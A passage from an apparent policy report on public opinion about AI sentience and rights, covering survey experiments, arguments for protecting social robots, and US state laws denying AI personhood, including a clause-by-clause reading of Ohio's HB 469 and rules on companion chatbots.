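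The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy and the second (256) only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) varied both. People rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100 on capacities such as having feelings and thinking analytically. They then said, on scales from 1 to 7, whether fairness applies to AI, whether people should treat AI well, whether AI may be harmful and whether they supported bans on advanced kinds of AI.

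The table shows, as Cohen's d, how much the sentient description changed the answers. The values for the third and fourth experiments are approximate, converted from the published F statistic using 2 × √(F/N), where N is the number of people.

| Measure | Second experiment | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind seen in Corion | 2.14 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
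| AI deserves good treatment | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| AI may be harmful | 0.32 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Support for bans | 0.30 | −0.15 | about 0 |

In the second experiment, Corion's mind score rose by about 45 points out of 100, and agreement that fairness applies to AI rose by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The effect on good treatment fell just short of statistical significance in that experiment but was clear in both larger ones.

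The drop from 2.14 to 0.26 probably makes the link between mind and morality look weaker than it is, because the first number is about Corion and the second is about AI in general. Reading about one AI tells people only a little about AI in general. If the researchers had asked whether it was wrong to make *Corion* work overtime, the effect on moral consideration might have been much larger. Also, people rated whether Corion had feelings just after reading that it had moods and emotions, so a high score mostly shows that they had read the description and went along with it.

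That explanation doesn't work for the link between fairness and bans, because both questions concern AI in general. In the largest experiment, the description still had a small effect on fairness and none on bans. With 1,451 people, the margin of error on the effect size d is about 0.1 either way, so any overall effect on bans in that experiment was probably tiny.

The results for bans also conflict. Support rose significantly in the second experiment and fell significantly in the third. The average of the three effects, weighted by experiment size, is almost exactly zero, though the effects differ from one another by more than chance would usually produce. The researchers offer two explanations for the reversal. ChatGPT had come out before the third experiment, and that experiment presented "autonomy" and "sentience" as separate, labelled ideas, which may have clashed with how people normally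 think about AI. The researchers removed the labels in the fourth experiment. If the labels had caused the fall, support for bans should have risen again, but it didn't. The remaining explanations are ChatGPT's release and chance.

The experiments measured support for only one kind of policy, so they don't show that seeing a mind in AI makes no difference to policy views in general. Concern for sentient AI gives people a reason to support banning its creation, to prevent suffering, and perhaps also a reason to oppose a ban, so that such beings can exist. If some people became more supportive and others less, and these shifts cancelled out, the average would stay the same. One of the three questions was about banning "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with the welfare of machines. The researchers didn't ask about laws to protect AI from mistreatment, which moral concern should affect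 most directly.

All four experiments recruited participants on Prolific. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the panel's low level of concern doesn't bias the comparison between groups. But people who have never talked with an AI might react to Corion differently, and Prolific has fewer of them.

### Fear moves with bans

Autonomy increased fear only slightly, with a d of 0.28 in the first experiment and roughly 0.24 and 0.11 in the two larger ones. Support for bans didn't rise significantly with it, even though people who thought AI more harmful were much more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

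A rough calculation removes most of the puzzle. In the first experiment harm and bans correlated 0.51. If fear of harm causes support for bans and accounts for that whole correlation, then a rise of 0.28 in fear should raise support by about

0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14

The experiment found an effect of 0.12, which can't be distinguished from zero with 254 people. The same calculation predicts an effect of about 0.06 for the largest experiment, which is also within the margin of error. Corion wasn't very frightening, so the finding that autonomy didn't change support for bans is not evidence against fear as a cause.

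Bullock and colleagues' national data fit this explanation. In their regression analysis, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI development and banning advanced forms of it. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing development and 0.59 higher on support for bans, with trust, age, politics and other characteristics held constant. People who trusted chatbots, robots and other AI technologies more supported both policies less.

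The same people answered the questions about risk and policy in one sitting, so the figures can't show that their fear came before their policy views. Someone who already wants AI stopped may describe it as dangerous for that reason. The analysis also left out how much mind people see in AI, so it doesn't show whether fear or mind perception better predicts policy support.

The paper reports that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people who trust AI companies and the technology equally. In that regression, the coefficients for trust in government are 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans. The plain correlations between trust in government and support for the two policies are close to zero, at −0.05 and −0.01. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies want less regulation. Two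 of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked whether governments are *able* to regulate AI, so part of the link may be that people support rules they expect to work.

Bullock and colleagues' averages are weak evidence that people are reacting to advanced AI in general more than to sentience. Support averaged 4.82 for banning sentient AI, only slightly above the 4.66 for banning AI smarter than humans and the 4.64 for banning the data centres that could train it. The gap should be larger if people objected to sentience in particular. If so, the 69% is partly a measure of how people react to advanced AI in general.

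When Dreksler and colleagues' survey asked directly, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. The people who read about Corion had no second AI to compare it with. In the two larger experiments, Corion's feelings made no clear difference to how harmful they thought AI was.

### Protection without personhood

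Rights for AI would need a legal form, such as legal personhood or standing. Legal personhood, which both people and companies have, is the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Standing is the right to bring a lawsuit. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults on Prolific about both, and about how much the law should protect the welfare of sentient AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. They told people to assume that the AI could feel pleasure and pain. The table compares sentient AI with four of the eight other groups in the survey.

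| Group | Protection people wanted (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI ranked last of the nine groups on both personhood and standing, but people still wanted the law to protect it about twice as much as they thought it did. They rated its current legal protection at 24.

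People wanted to protect corporations less than anything else on the list, yet more people accepted legal personhood for corporations than for animals or sentient AI. Most people apparently don't base legal personhood on the ability to suffer. A campaign that convinced the public that AI can feel would still have to convince it that AI should therefore have legal personhood.

Dreksler and colleagues also found that people distinguished between rights and protections. When asked about an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, strong majorities wanted to hold it accountable for its actions, and more people agreed than disagreed that it should be respected and protected by law. Support was lowest for freedoms and civil rights such as voting. The item closest to what GPT-4o's users wanted was "computing rights", including maintenance and access to energy, which 49% of the public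 supported.

### Where researchers and the public differ

Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned no topic beyond AI, so it's less likely that people chose to answer because they were interested in machine consciousness.

The two groups had similar expectations. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that AI already had subjective experience, and the median member of the public said 5%. For 2034, the medians were 25% and 30%. On average, both groups said they would need to be just over 60% sure before giving an AI at least some moral consideration. So people don't demand proof, but most were far below their own threshold at the time of the survey.

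The public and researchers differed more over what to do. Of the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate AI with subjective experience immediately, while researchers split 41% to 40%. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. Most people in both groups wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now (85% of the public and 68% of researchers), but the wording left unclear whether the safeguards were to protect people or AI. Most of the policy questions had the same ambiguity, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which concern lay behind the answers.

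If legislators rely on AI researchers for advice, they will hear less support for restrictions than they would from voters.

### Will AI rights divide the public?

Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge and one of Dreksler's co-authors, predicted in his essay *AI rights will divide us* that people will disagree a lot about AI rights. He expects many people to form strong bonds with humanlike AI and want it protected, and others to resist because protection would cost money or because they think free AI would be dangerous. The 2026 chapter *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* repeats the prediction and adds that disagreement could lead to political polarisation and unstable regulation.

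*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) presents the prediction as one of three possible futures. The public might instead stay sceptical for a very long time, or gradually accept that AI can feel. Caviola thinks the issue could become as politicised as abortion, though he considers widespread violence unlikely.

People already disagree about whether AI could have feelings. Caviola reports that in a study he did with Ali Ladak, 44% said it never could, 25% said it could and 31% were unsure. His essay also cites the survey by Dreksler and colleagues as a sign that the basis for disagreement exists. But the prediction came partly from that survey, so we can't also use the survey to test it. The AIMS series is a better test because other researchers ran it and it covers several years.

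In 2021, 35% of Americans in the national sample thought AI could one day be sentient, 24% thought it couldn't and 42% weren't sure. In 2024 the figures were 35%, 25% and 40%. The share who believed sentient AI already existed was 18% in 2021 and 17% in 2024, even though ChatGPT came out in between. If the public were splitting into camps, the undecided share should have fallen by more than two points. For now, the results look more like the confusion in Caviola's forecast than the conflict.

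The issue isn't strongly partisan either. Martínez and Winter found that liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to accept it as a person, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on legal standing. The size of the gap in protection is unclear. The paper reports 47.9 points for each step on a seven-step political scale, which is impossible because the protection scale stops at 100. The figure is probably a misprint for another number in the model. Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans, and that politics made no difference to support for slowing AI down. A politician could still build on these small differences, since liberals lean towards protecting sentient AI and conservatives towards preventing it.

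The evidence for lasting scepticism is stronger than the title of Caviola's essay suggests. He and Ladak asked participants to imagine an hour-long video call in 2200 with a colleague named Emma, who is warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a human. Participants then read that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants attributed more feeling to an ant than to Emma. Her rating rose only marginally when participants imagined knowing her for a year, or when they read that she had a perfectly humanlike body or an exact digital copy of a human brain.

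An AI that pleaded with people was only slightly more successful at convincing them it could suffer. Carter Allen and Caviola had people play a game against a version of GPT-4 in which they could earn more money by harming it. When they did, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop. People rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards. Most seem to have thought the pleas were fake.

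These results are evidence against a wave of public sympathy as AI becomes more humanlike. But imagining Emma is very different from talking to an AI companion every night for a year, and the users of Replika and GPT-4o were hardly typical. An average can also stay low while a minority becomes completely convinced. Caviola's prediction requires only two committed groups, and a national survey of a thousand people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the country.

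Several US states have moved to rule out legal status for AI before it is clear which of the three futures will arrive. In an AI Frontiers article, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Caviola argues that they should keep their options open.

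## What lawmakers have proposed and passed

Animals are generally not legal persons in the United States, but someone who tortures a dog can go to prison. Legislators could likewise refuse to make AI a legal person and still protect it. Kate Darling, who led the mallet experiment, suggested in 2012 that the law might treat social robots much as it treats animals.

### Protecting robots as the law protects animals

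In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether the emotions people project onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, modelled on animal abuse laws. Her argument doesn't require robots to feel anything, because both of her reasons concern people. If many people hate to see anyone torment a robot, and the law can easily prevent it, legislators have a reason to act. Darling also drew on Immanuel Kant's view that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to one another. Cruelty to a lifelike robot might have the same effect.

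At a 2013 workshop in Geneva, Darling's team gave participants Pleos, robots shaped like baby dinosaurs. The participants named the robots and played with them, and then Darling asked them to torture and kill the robots. Most hesitated, according to Lalji's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* The workshop had no controls, so Darling drew no firm conclusions and went on to design the mallet experiment.

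Such hesitation supports her first reason, since it suggests that people mind hurting robots. Kant's argument requires separate evidence that people who hurt robots go on to treat humans or animals worse.

### Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people

Darling herself treated this as an open question, telling Lalji that she wanted to find out whether robots could make people less empathetic. She relied mainly on an analogy with animal abuse. In most US states, she said, finding animal abuse in a home with children automatically triggers a child-abuse investigation, so people who brutalise their robots might deserve similar attention.

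Animal abuse could be linked to child abuse because hurting animals makes people more violent, or because violent people hurt whoever is within reach. Either way, investigators can treat animal abuse as a warning sign. But a law against hurting robots would protect people only if hurting robots made people more violent. Otherwise, it would hide a warning sign without making violent people any less violent.

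None of the experiments in which people hit, shocked or dismembered robots tracked how participants later treated other people. The closest large body of evidence is on violent video games, and it is mixed. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies and found that young people who played more violent games later became slightly more aggressive. *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated with Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) found no link in about 1,000 British teenagers. Attacking a robot is a physical act, so it could affect people more than a game does, but that is a guess.

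Cruelty could also spread by example. In a paper on four arguments for regulating violence towards robots, Sweeney quotes David Levy's claim that how we treat humanlike conscious robots will show the people around us how to treat other humans. That argument would justify restricting what people do to robots in front of others, especially children, but not what they do alone.

Darling's audiences raised other objections. After a talk in 2013, someone objected that people might be just as reluctant to torture a stuffed animal, which nobody proposes to protect. Darling cited evidence from the psychologist Sherry Turkle that children distinguish robots from stuffed animals. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) also reports Tim Davies's objection that Darling was arguing about character, whereas the law generally forbids acts because of their consequences.

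Darling had told the audience about a woman who said she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person. According to Zuckerman, Darling answered yes. The mallet experiment doesn't support such a confident judgment, because the link between compassion and hesitation was far too weak to reveal any one person's character.

Without evidence that cruelty to robots makes people crueler to others, the case for protecting robots rests mainly on people's distress at seeing them abused. That distress could justify a modest rule against abusing robots in public, but it could hardly justify prison sentences.

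### Tools, appearances and relationships

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks the law should discourage people from sympathizing with robots. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that robots are tools that people build and own, and that treating them as more than tools wastes care that humans need and lets manufacturers shift blame onto their products. She concluded that designers should avoid building robots that people could have obligations to.

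Darling partly agrees. She told Lalji that the armed forces should discourage soldiers from seeing bomb-disposal robots as pets, because of stories of people risking their lives to save one. But she thought the same tendency could be useful in schools and health care.

In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart (2016) object to letting a robot's appearance influence the law. Lawyers often understand a new technology through a metaphor, and the wrong one can lead to bad rules. Richards and Smart most want lawyers to reject the metaphor that robots are "just like people", along with the idea that humanoid robots differ meaningfully from others. They call this the *Android Fallacy*. For example, if two delivery robots run the same software and do the same job, giving one a face should not change how the law treats it. Burkert's (2014) review of their work, *About Fallacies*,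 discusses the worry that the wrong metaphor would relieve designers of responsibility.

This is a strong objection to any law meant to protect robots for their own sake. People in the conjoint experiment thought it more wrong to harm an AI with a humanlike body, but having such a body is not evidence that an AI can feel pain. The objection is weaker against Darling's proposed law, which would protect people from distress and from becoming callous. If a humanoid robot's cries upset people more than a vacuum cleaner's beeps, lawmakers who want to prevent that distress have a reason to treat the two machines differently.

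In *Robot Rights* (2018), the philosopher David Gunkel argues that people decide how to treat others through their relationships with them, usually without first proving that the other has a mind. He rejects the assumption that a robot must have the right inner properties before it can matter morally. Telling people to regard social robots as tools, as Bryson wants, also ignores how people respond to them. An advantage of Gunkel's approach is that it doesn't require proof of machine consciousness, which may never come. However, if relationships create moral claims, a company could create such claims by making a product lovable, and might then use them to resist regulation.

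### Electronic persons

Europe's best-known proposal to give robots a legal status came in a resolution of 16 February 2017, in which the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. Members worried that if a robot learned and acted in ways its maker could not foresee, anyone it harmed might struggle to prove that a human was at fault. The proposal had little to do with people's feelings for robots. The resolution did not change the law.

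In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that the existing kinds of personhood did not fit. A status modelled on human personhood would imply human rights, and one modelled on a company's would require people behind the robot to direct it. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes that more recent official documents tend to warn against anthropomorphising AI. One United Nations report lists "fake friends" among AI's harms.

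The US state of Delaware may grant something similar through company law. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) write in *The Rights Monster* that the state is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. The company would be the legal person, but the agent would in practice control its property and contracts. Most state bans on AI personhood would not obviously prevent this. Caviola and his co-author point out in AI Frontiers that the laws passed so far do not address whether something that isn't a person may run a corporation.

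### The states that ruled out AI personhood

No American court has recognised an AI as a person, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025). Legislators in a dozen states have nevertheless introduced bills since 2022 to prevent such recognition or to declare that AI cannot be conscious. The table shows the four bills that became law and the two best-known ones that did not.

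| State | What the measure does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and "environmental elements" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's laws | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI, animals, plants, weather and more | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
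| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Would deny AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Would deny AI personhood and declare it nonsentient | Not passed, and unlikely to pass before the session ends |

AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans, but North Dakota's is doubtful. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the original bill would have prohibited granting personhood to AI, animals and even corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition and kept only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Tennessee's law also relies on a definition, but it names AI. It passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6 and became Public Chapter 781, according to FastDemocracy.

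The early sponsors were mostly worried about animals and nature. Liebman recounts that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Kalantry quotes a statement in which Nichols also said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". These bills were a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, and Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT came out.

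Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's law, said that groups such as the World Economic Forum were trying to "phase out Congress" and the state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. In an interview a few months after the law passed, he argued that AI had expanded in ways nobody could have anticipated (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023).

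Even recent bills sometimes include AI almost by accident. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that a state representative responded with a bill denying legal status to AI along with atmospheric gases, weather and astronomical objects. Bills in Missouri and South Carolina contain the same eleven categories, copied from Utah's law.

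### When sympathy for machines provokes a ban

Since 2025, bill sponsors have talked much more about people's relationships with AI. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, told Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. "We're starting to see stories of people trying to marry AI companions," he said, adding that people were confused about whether these systems were sentient.

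Tennessee Representative Michele Reneau cited "intense emotional attachments" to chatbots that had ended in suicide or unhealthy relationships. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) also mentions companies that appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's proposal to ban AI personhood, showed a reporter a social media post about a woman in Japan who had married her AI boyfriend (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Claggett says the law needs prohibitions because computers are getting better at acting like humans (Landymore, *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage*).

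These statements suggest that when some people see a mind in AI, others who don't can be moved to oppose legal status for it. The sponsors saw no mind in the machines themselves but were alarmed that other people did, or might soon. A few devoted users and some news stories about them are enough to create this kind of policy pressure. In the national surveys, the share of Americans who thought sentient AI already existed barely changed between 2021 and 2024, so the sponsors were probably not responding to a change in general opinion.

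But the same sponsors gave other reasons, and their speeches don't show which ones mattered most. Maynard said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to prevent companies from blaming accidents on AI. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), he appealed to the principle that rights come from a Creator. Claggett also gave a religious reason, that only humans bear the image of God. A politician may mention robot weddings just because reporters will quote it. Many legislators who voted for these bills may have thought they were stating the obvious.

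The sponsors were mostly Republican, but support is broader. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that defendants can't use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The near-unanimous votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee also suggest that few legislators see much to lose by supporting a ban.

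*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of an investigation into all these bills, reports almost no organised opposition to them. GPT-4o's supporters organised petitions and a hashtag, but they wanted access to a product, and few of their demands would have required a court to recognise the model as a person.

### Ohio's bill, clause by clause

Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. It goes further than the laws other states have passed, and most of its provisions concern who pays when AI causes harm. The table summarises the bill's twelve sections, based on the text in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*.

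| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1357.01 | Define AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, and exclude it from the word "person" |
| 1357.02 | Declare AI nonsentient for all purposes of state law, deny it personhood and forbid treating it as conscious |
| 1357.03 | Void any marriage or similar union between an AI and a human, or between two AIs |
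| 1357.04 | Bar AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager |
| 1357.05 | Bar AI from owning property, and assign its assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it |
| 1357.06 | Hold the owner or user responsible for harm, and allow claims against developers and manufacturers for defects |
| 1357.07 | Require owners to supervise AI that could affect people's welfare, property or safety |
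| 1357.08 | Void any attempt to hold an AI itself liable |
| 1357.09 | Require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety mechanisms |
| 1357.10 | Prevent companies from escaping liability just by calling an AI "aligned" or "ethically trained" |
| 1357.11 | Limit when an injured person can sue a parent company or other controlling party |
| 1357.12 | Require owners or developers to report incidents involving death, serious injury or major property damage |

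The definition of AI in the first section is very broad. Cory Scott, a cybersecurity expert at Cleveland State University, told legislators that it would cover spellcheckers and GPS navigation. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether someone with an AI-driven brain implant could still marry. That reading seems far-fetched, because the bill counts every natural person as a person, with or without an implant. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

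The ban on marriage drew the most ridicule, including from the television host Stephen Colbert. Alexander and Simon agree that nobody should be able to marry ChatGPT. They also cite a survey of about 1,000 American high school students, 19% of whom said that they or someone they knew had had a romance with an AI. The share who had had one themselves could be much smaller, since dozens of students can know the same person. A practical argument for the ban is that a spouse can have legal power over medical and financial decisions.

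The ban on AI managers in section 1357.04 could matter more in practice. If an Ohio company tried to put an AI agent in charge, as Delaware's proposal would allow, the appointment would be void.

The liability rule in section 1357.06 makes "the owner or user" responsible for harm, even when people use the AI as intended. An owner includes anyone who creates, deploys, operates or controls the system. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice and she passes it on to a friend, who is injured. The company is an owner because it operates the chatbot, and the customer is a user, but the bill doesn't specify how a court should divide responsibility between them.

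TechNet, an industry group whose members include leading AI firms, called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and said product liability law already covers defective designs. According to Evans, Scott disagreed that existing law covers them, because courts generally don't treat software as a tangible product. Claggett promised not to blame companies for misuse if their software was correct.

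Section 1357.11 gives companies some protection. Anyone seeking money from a parent company would have to prove, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary or had misused its corporate structure to hide who was liable. Courts already make such claims difficult, so the section may change little, but it is an odd provision for a bill that supporters praised for closing a loophole.

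The House technology committee held three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity*. Claggett said amendments were coming. A year later, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state still had no substantial AI regulations and was unlikely to pass any before the December deadline. Bills that haven't passed by then have to start again in the next session.

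### Whether a ban protects anyone

The best argument for denying AI personhood is that personhood could protect developers from having to pay for harm their AI causes. Kalantry compares AI with companies. When a company harms someone, the victim usually sues the company and can't reach its shareholders' own money. If an AI were a person, the victim might likewise have to sue the AI instead of its developer, and unlike most companies, the AI would probably have no money. Lawmakers could require it to carry insurance, but nobody knows how much harm it might cause, so the coverage could easily be too small.

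This is a good reason not to grant AI personhood carelessly, but a weaker reason for a ban, because AI isn't a person now and victims can already sue its makers. California has dealt more directly with the excuse Maynard was worried about. As Kalantry describes it, a recent state law prevents defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, and does so without settling what an AI is.

A ban also leaves open the more immediate question of whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that some states haven't settled this, and that products and services have very different liability rules. Someone harmed by a chatbot would probably benefit more from a clear answer than from a declaration that the chatbot isn't a person.

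Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI rights more broadly. They argue that today's AI probably isn't conscious and that, even if it were, its consciousness would be the wrong kind to support personhood, partly because many copies of an AI can run at once. They also fear that a few limited rights would lead to others, until AI systems had enough legal power to displace humans. They recommend that humans keep control over AI systems and that courts be able to read the reasons for an AI's decisions.

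If each AI had a vote, a company could create a million voters overnight by copying one AI, as AI Frontiers points out. But a law could deny AI the vote without prohibiting every other kind of legal status.

Some scholars think that a limited legal status would make AI *more* accountable. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an advanced AI agent that could own property and make contracts would have something to lose if it broke the law. Like a company, the agent wouldn't need to be conscious, but it would need stable goals that fines or lost computing power would frustrate, and it would have to respond to such threats as companies do. Nobody knows whether future agents will meet these conditions.

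Several sponsors of state bills say that only humans can be persons, but their own laws make an exception for corporations. Kalantry found that legislators in Idaho and Utah tie personhood to human genetics, which explains why they count embryos as persons but doesn't account for companies. The exception is easy to defend because corporate personhood is useful, but someone could argue on the same grounds that AI personhood might one day be useful too.

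### Whether a ban settles the question permanently

An essay in The Regulatory Review objects that these laws permanently close the question of AI personhood. None of them expires or requires legislators to consider new scientific evidence. The essay proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, or a review if a scientific body found that the evidence had changed materially. It cites the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the science develops.

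A legislature can repeal these bans like any ordinary law, so "permanently" is too strong. Without a ban, a judge could in principle recognise some limited status for an AI in a particular case. A ban leaves that decision to legislators, so supporters of AI status would have to persuade a majority of them to reopen an issue on which some chambers voted almost unanimously. Opponents may also be able to overturn a ban in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that it violates the separation of powers.

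The criticism is much stronger against bills that declare AI nonsentient, as Ohio's does, because a vote can settle who may own property but not whether a machine feels anything. Alexander and Simon point out that states stop people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. They also contrast Ohio's bill with the model American law on brain death, which ties the legal question to medical evidence that experts can update.

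A declaration of nonsentience also adds little to the bill's practical aims, since Ohio could void AI marriages and make companies pay for harm without it. Claggett seems to want it for its own sake. He told Evans he was trying to define what "will forever and always be non-sentient".

Neither kind of law would necessarily rule out Darling's proposal. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals and still punish cruelty to them. Because her argument is about how cruelty affects people, a state could ban the abuse of social robots while declaring them all nonsentient. That combination might suit the many Americans who care more about legal protection for sentient AI than about legal personhood for it, though denying its sentience would disappoint some of them.

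### Rules on humanlike design

Legislators have had more success passing rules about how AI systems behave towards people. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that restrict how chatbots interact with people, especially children, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Connecticut's law bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the chatbots have safeguards against encouraging self-destructive behaviour and give parents tools to manage their children's use.

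New York and California had passed laws earlier. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users of AI companions that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. It also requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders to users the company knows are minors. Its sponsor, Steve Padilla, cited teenagers who had killed themselves after forming relationships with chatbots.

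In December 2025, China's internet regulator published broader draft rules on humanlike AI interaction. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Companies would have to remind users that they were talking to AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours and step in when they showed signs of dependence. Companies could not design a service to replace people's social relationships. The regulator presented the draft as a way to encourage the industry while managing its risks.

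Child safety motivates many of the American rules and some of the personhood bans, but the bans do much less to protect children. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* expresses doubt that blocking a lawsuit against an AI would stop a child from becoming attached to ChatGPT. Maynard evidently saw the need for both kinds of law, since he also proposed a ban on giving minors access to social AI companions alongside his personhood bill. The proposed ban passed the Oklahoma House and then, like the personhood bill, stalled in the Senate.

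Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not weaken attachment much either. The people who mourned their Replika companions knew they were using an app. Reminders could still help children, or adults who have lost track of the difference. Scott suggested that Ohio adopt the reminders proposed in the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, because they can help "break the illusion of consciousness" after long use.

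Critics also worry that weak rules will make stronger ones less likely. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six bills that closely resembled Oregon's law. All but one exempted chatbots built into another service. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was tracking the Hawaii bill, feared that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

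State rules of this kind face less federal opposition than most other state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, but the White House said it would not target laws that protect children. Maynard told HPPR he did not think any of his bills would have conflicted with the order. This gives states a reason to present rules on companion chatbots as child protection, even when adults are attached to the chatbots too.

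Tennessee considered a bill with the harshest restriction on humanlike design. Developers could have faced criminal charges for training an AI to act as a companion, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. In April 2026, the month the personhood ban became law, legislators replaced the entire bill with an order for a study of AI, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The report is due by 31 January 2027.
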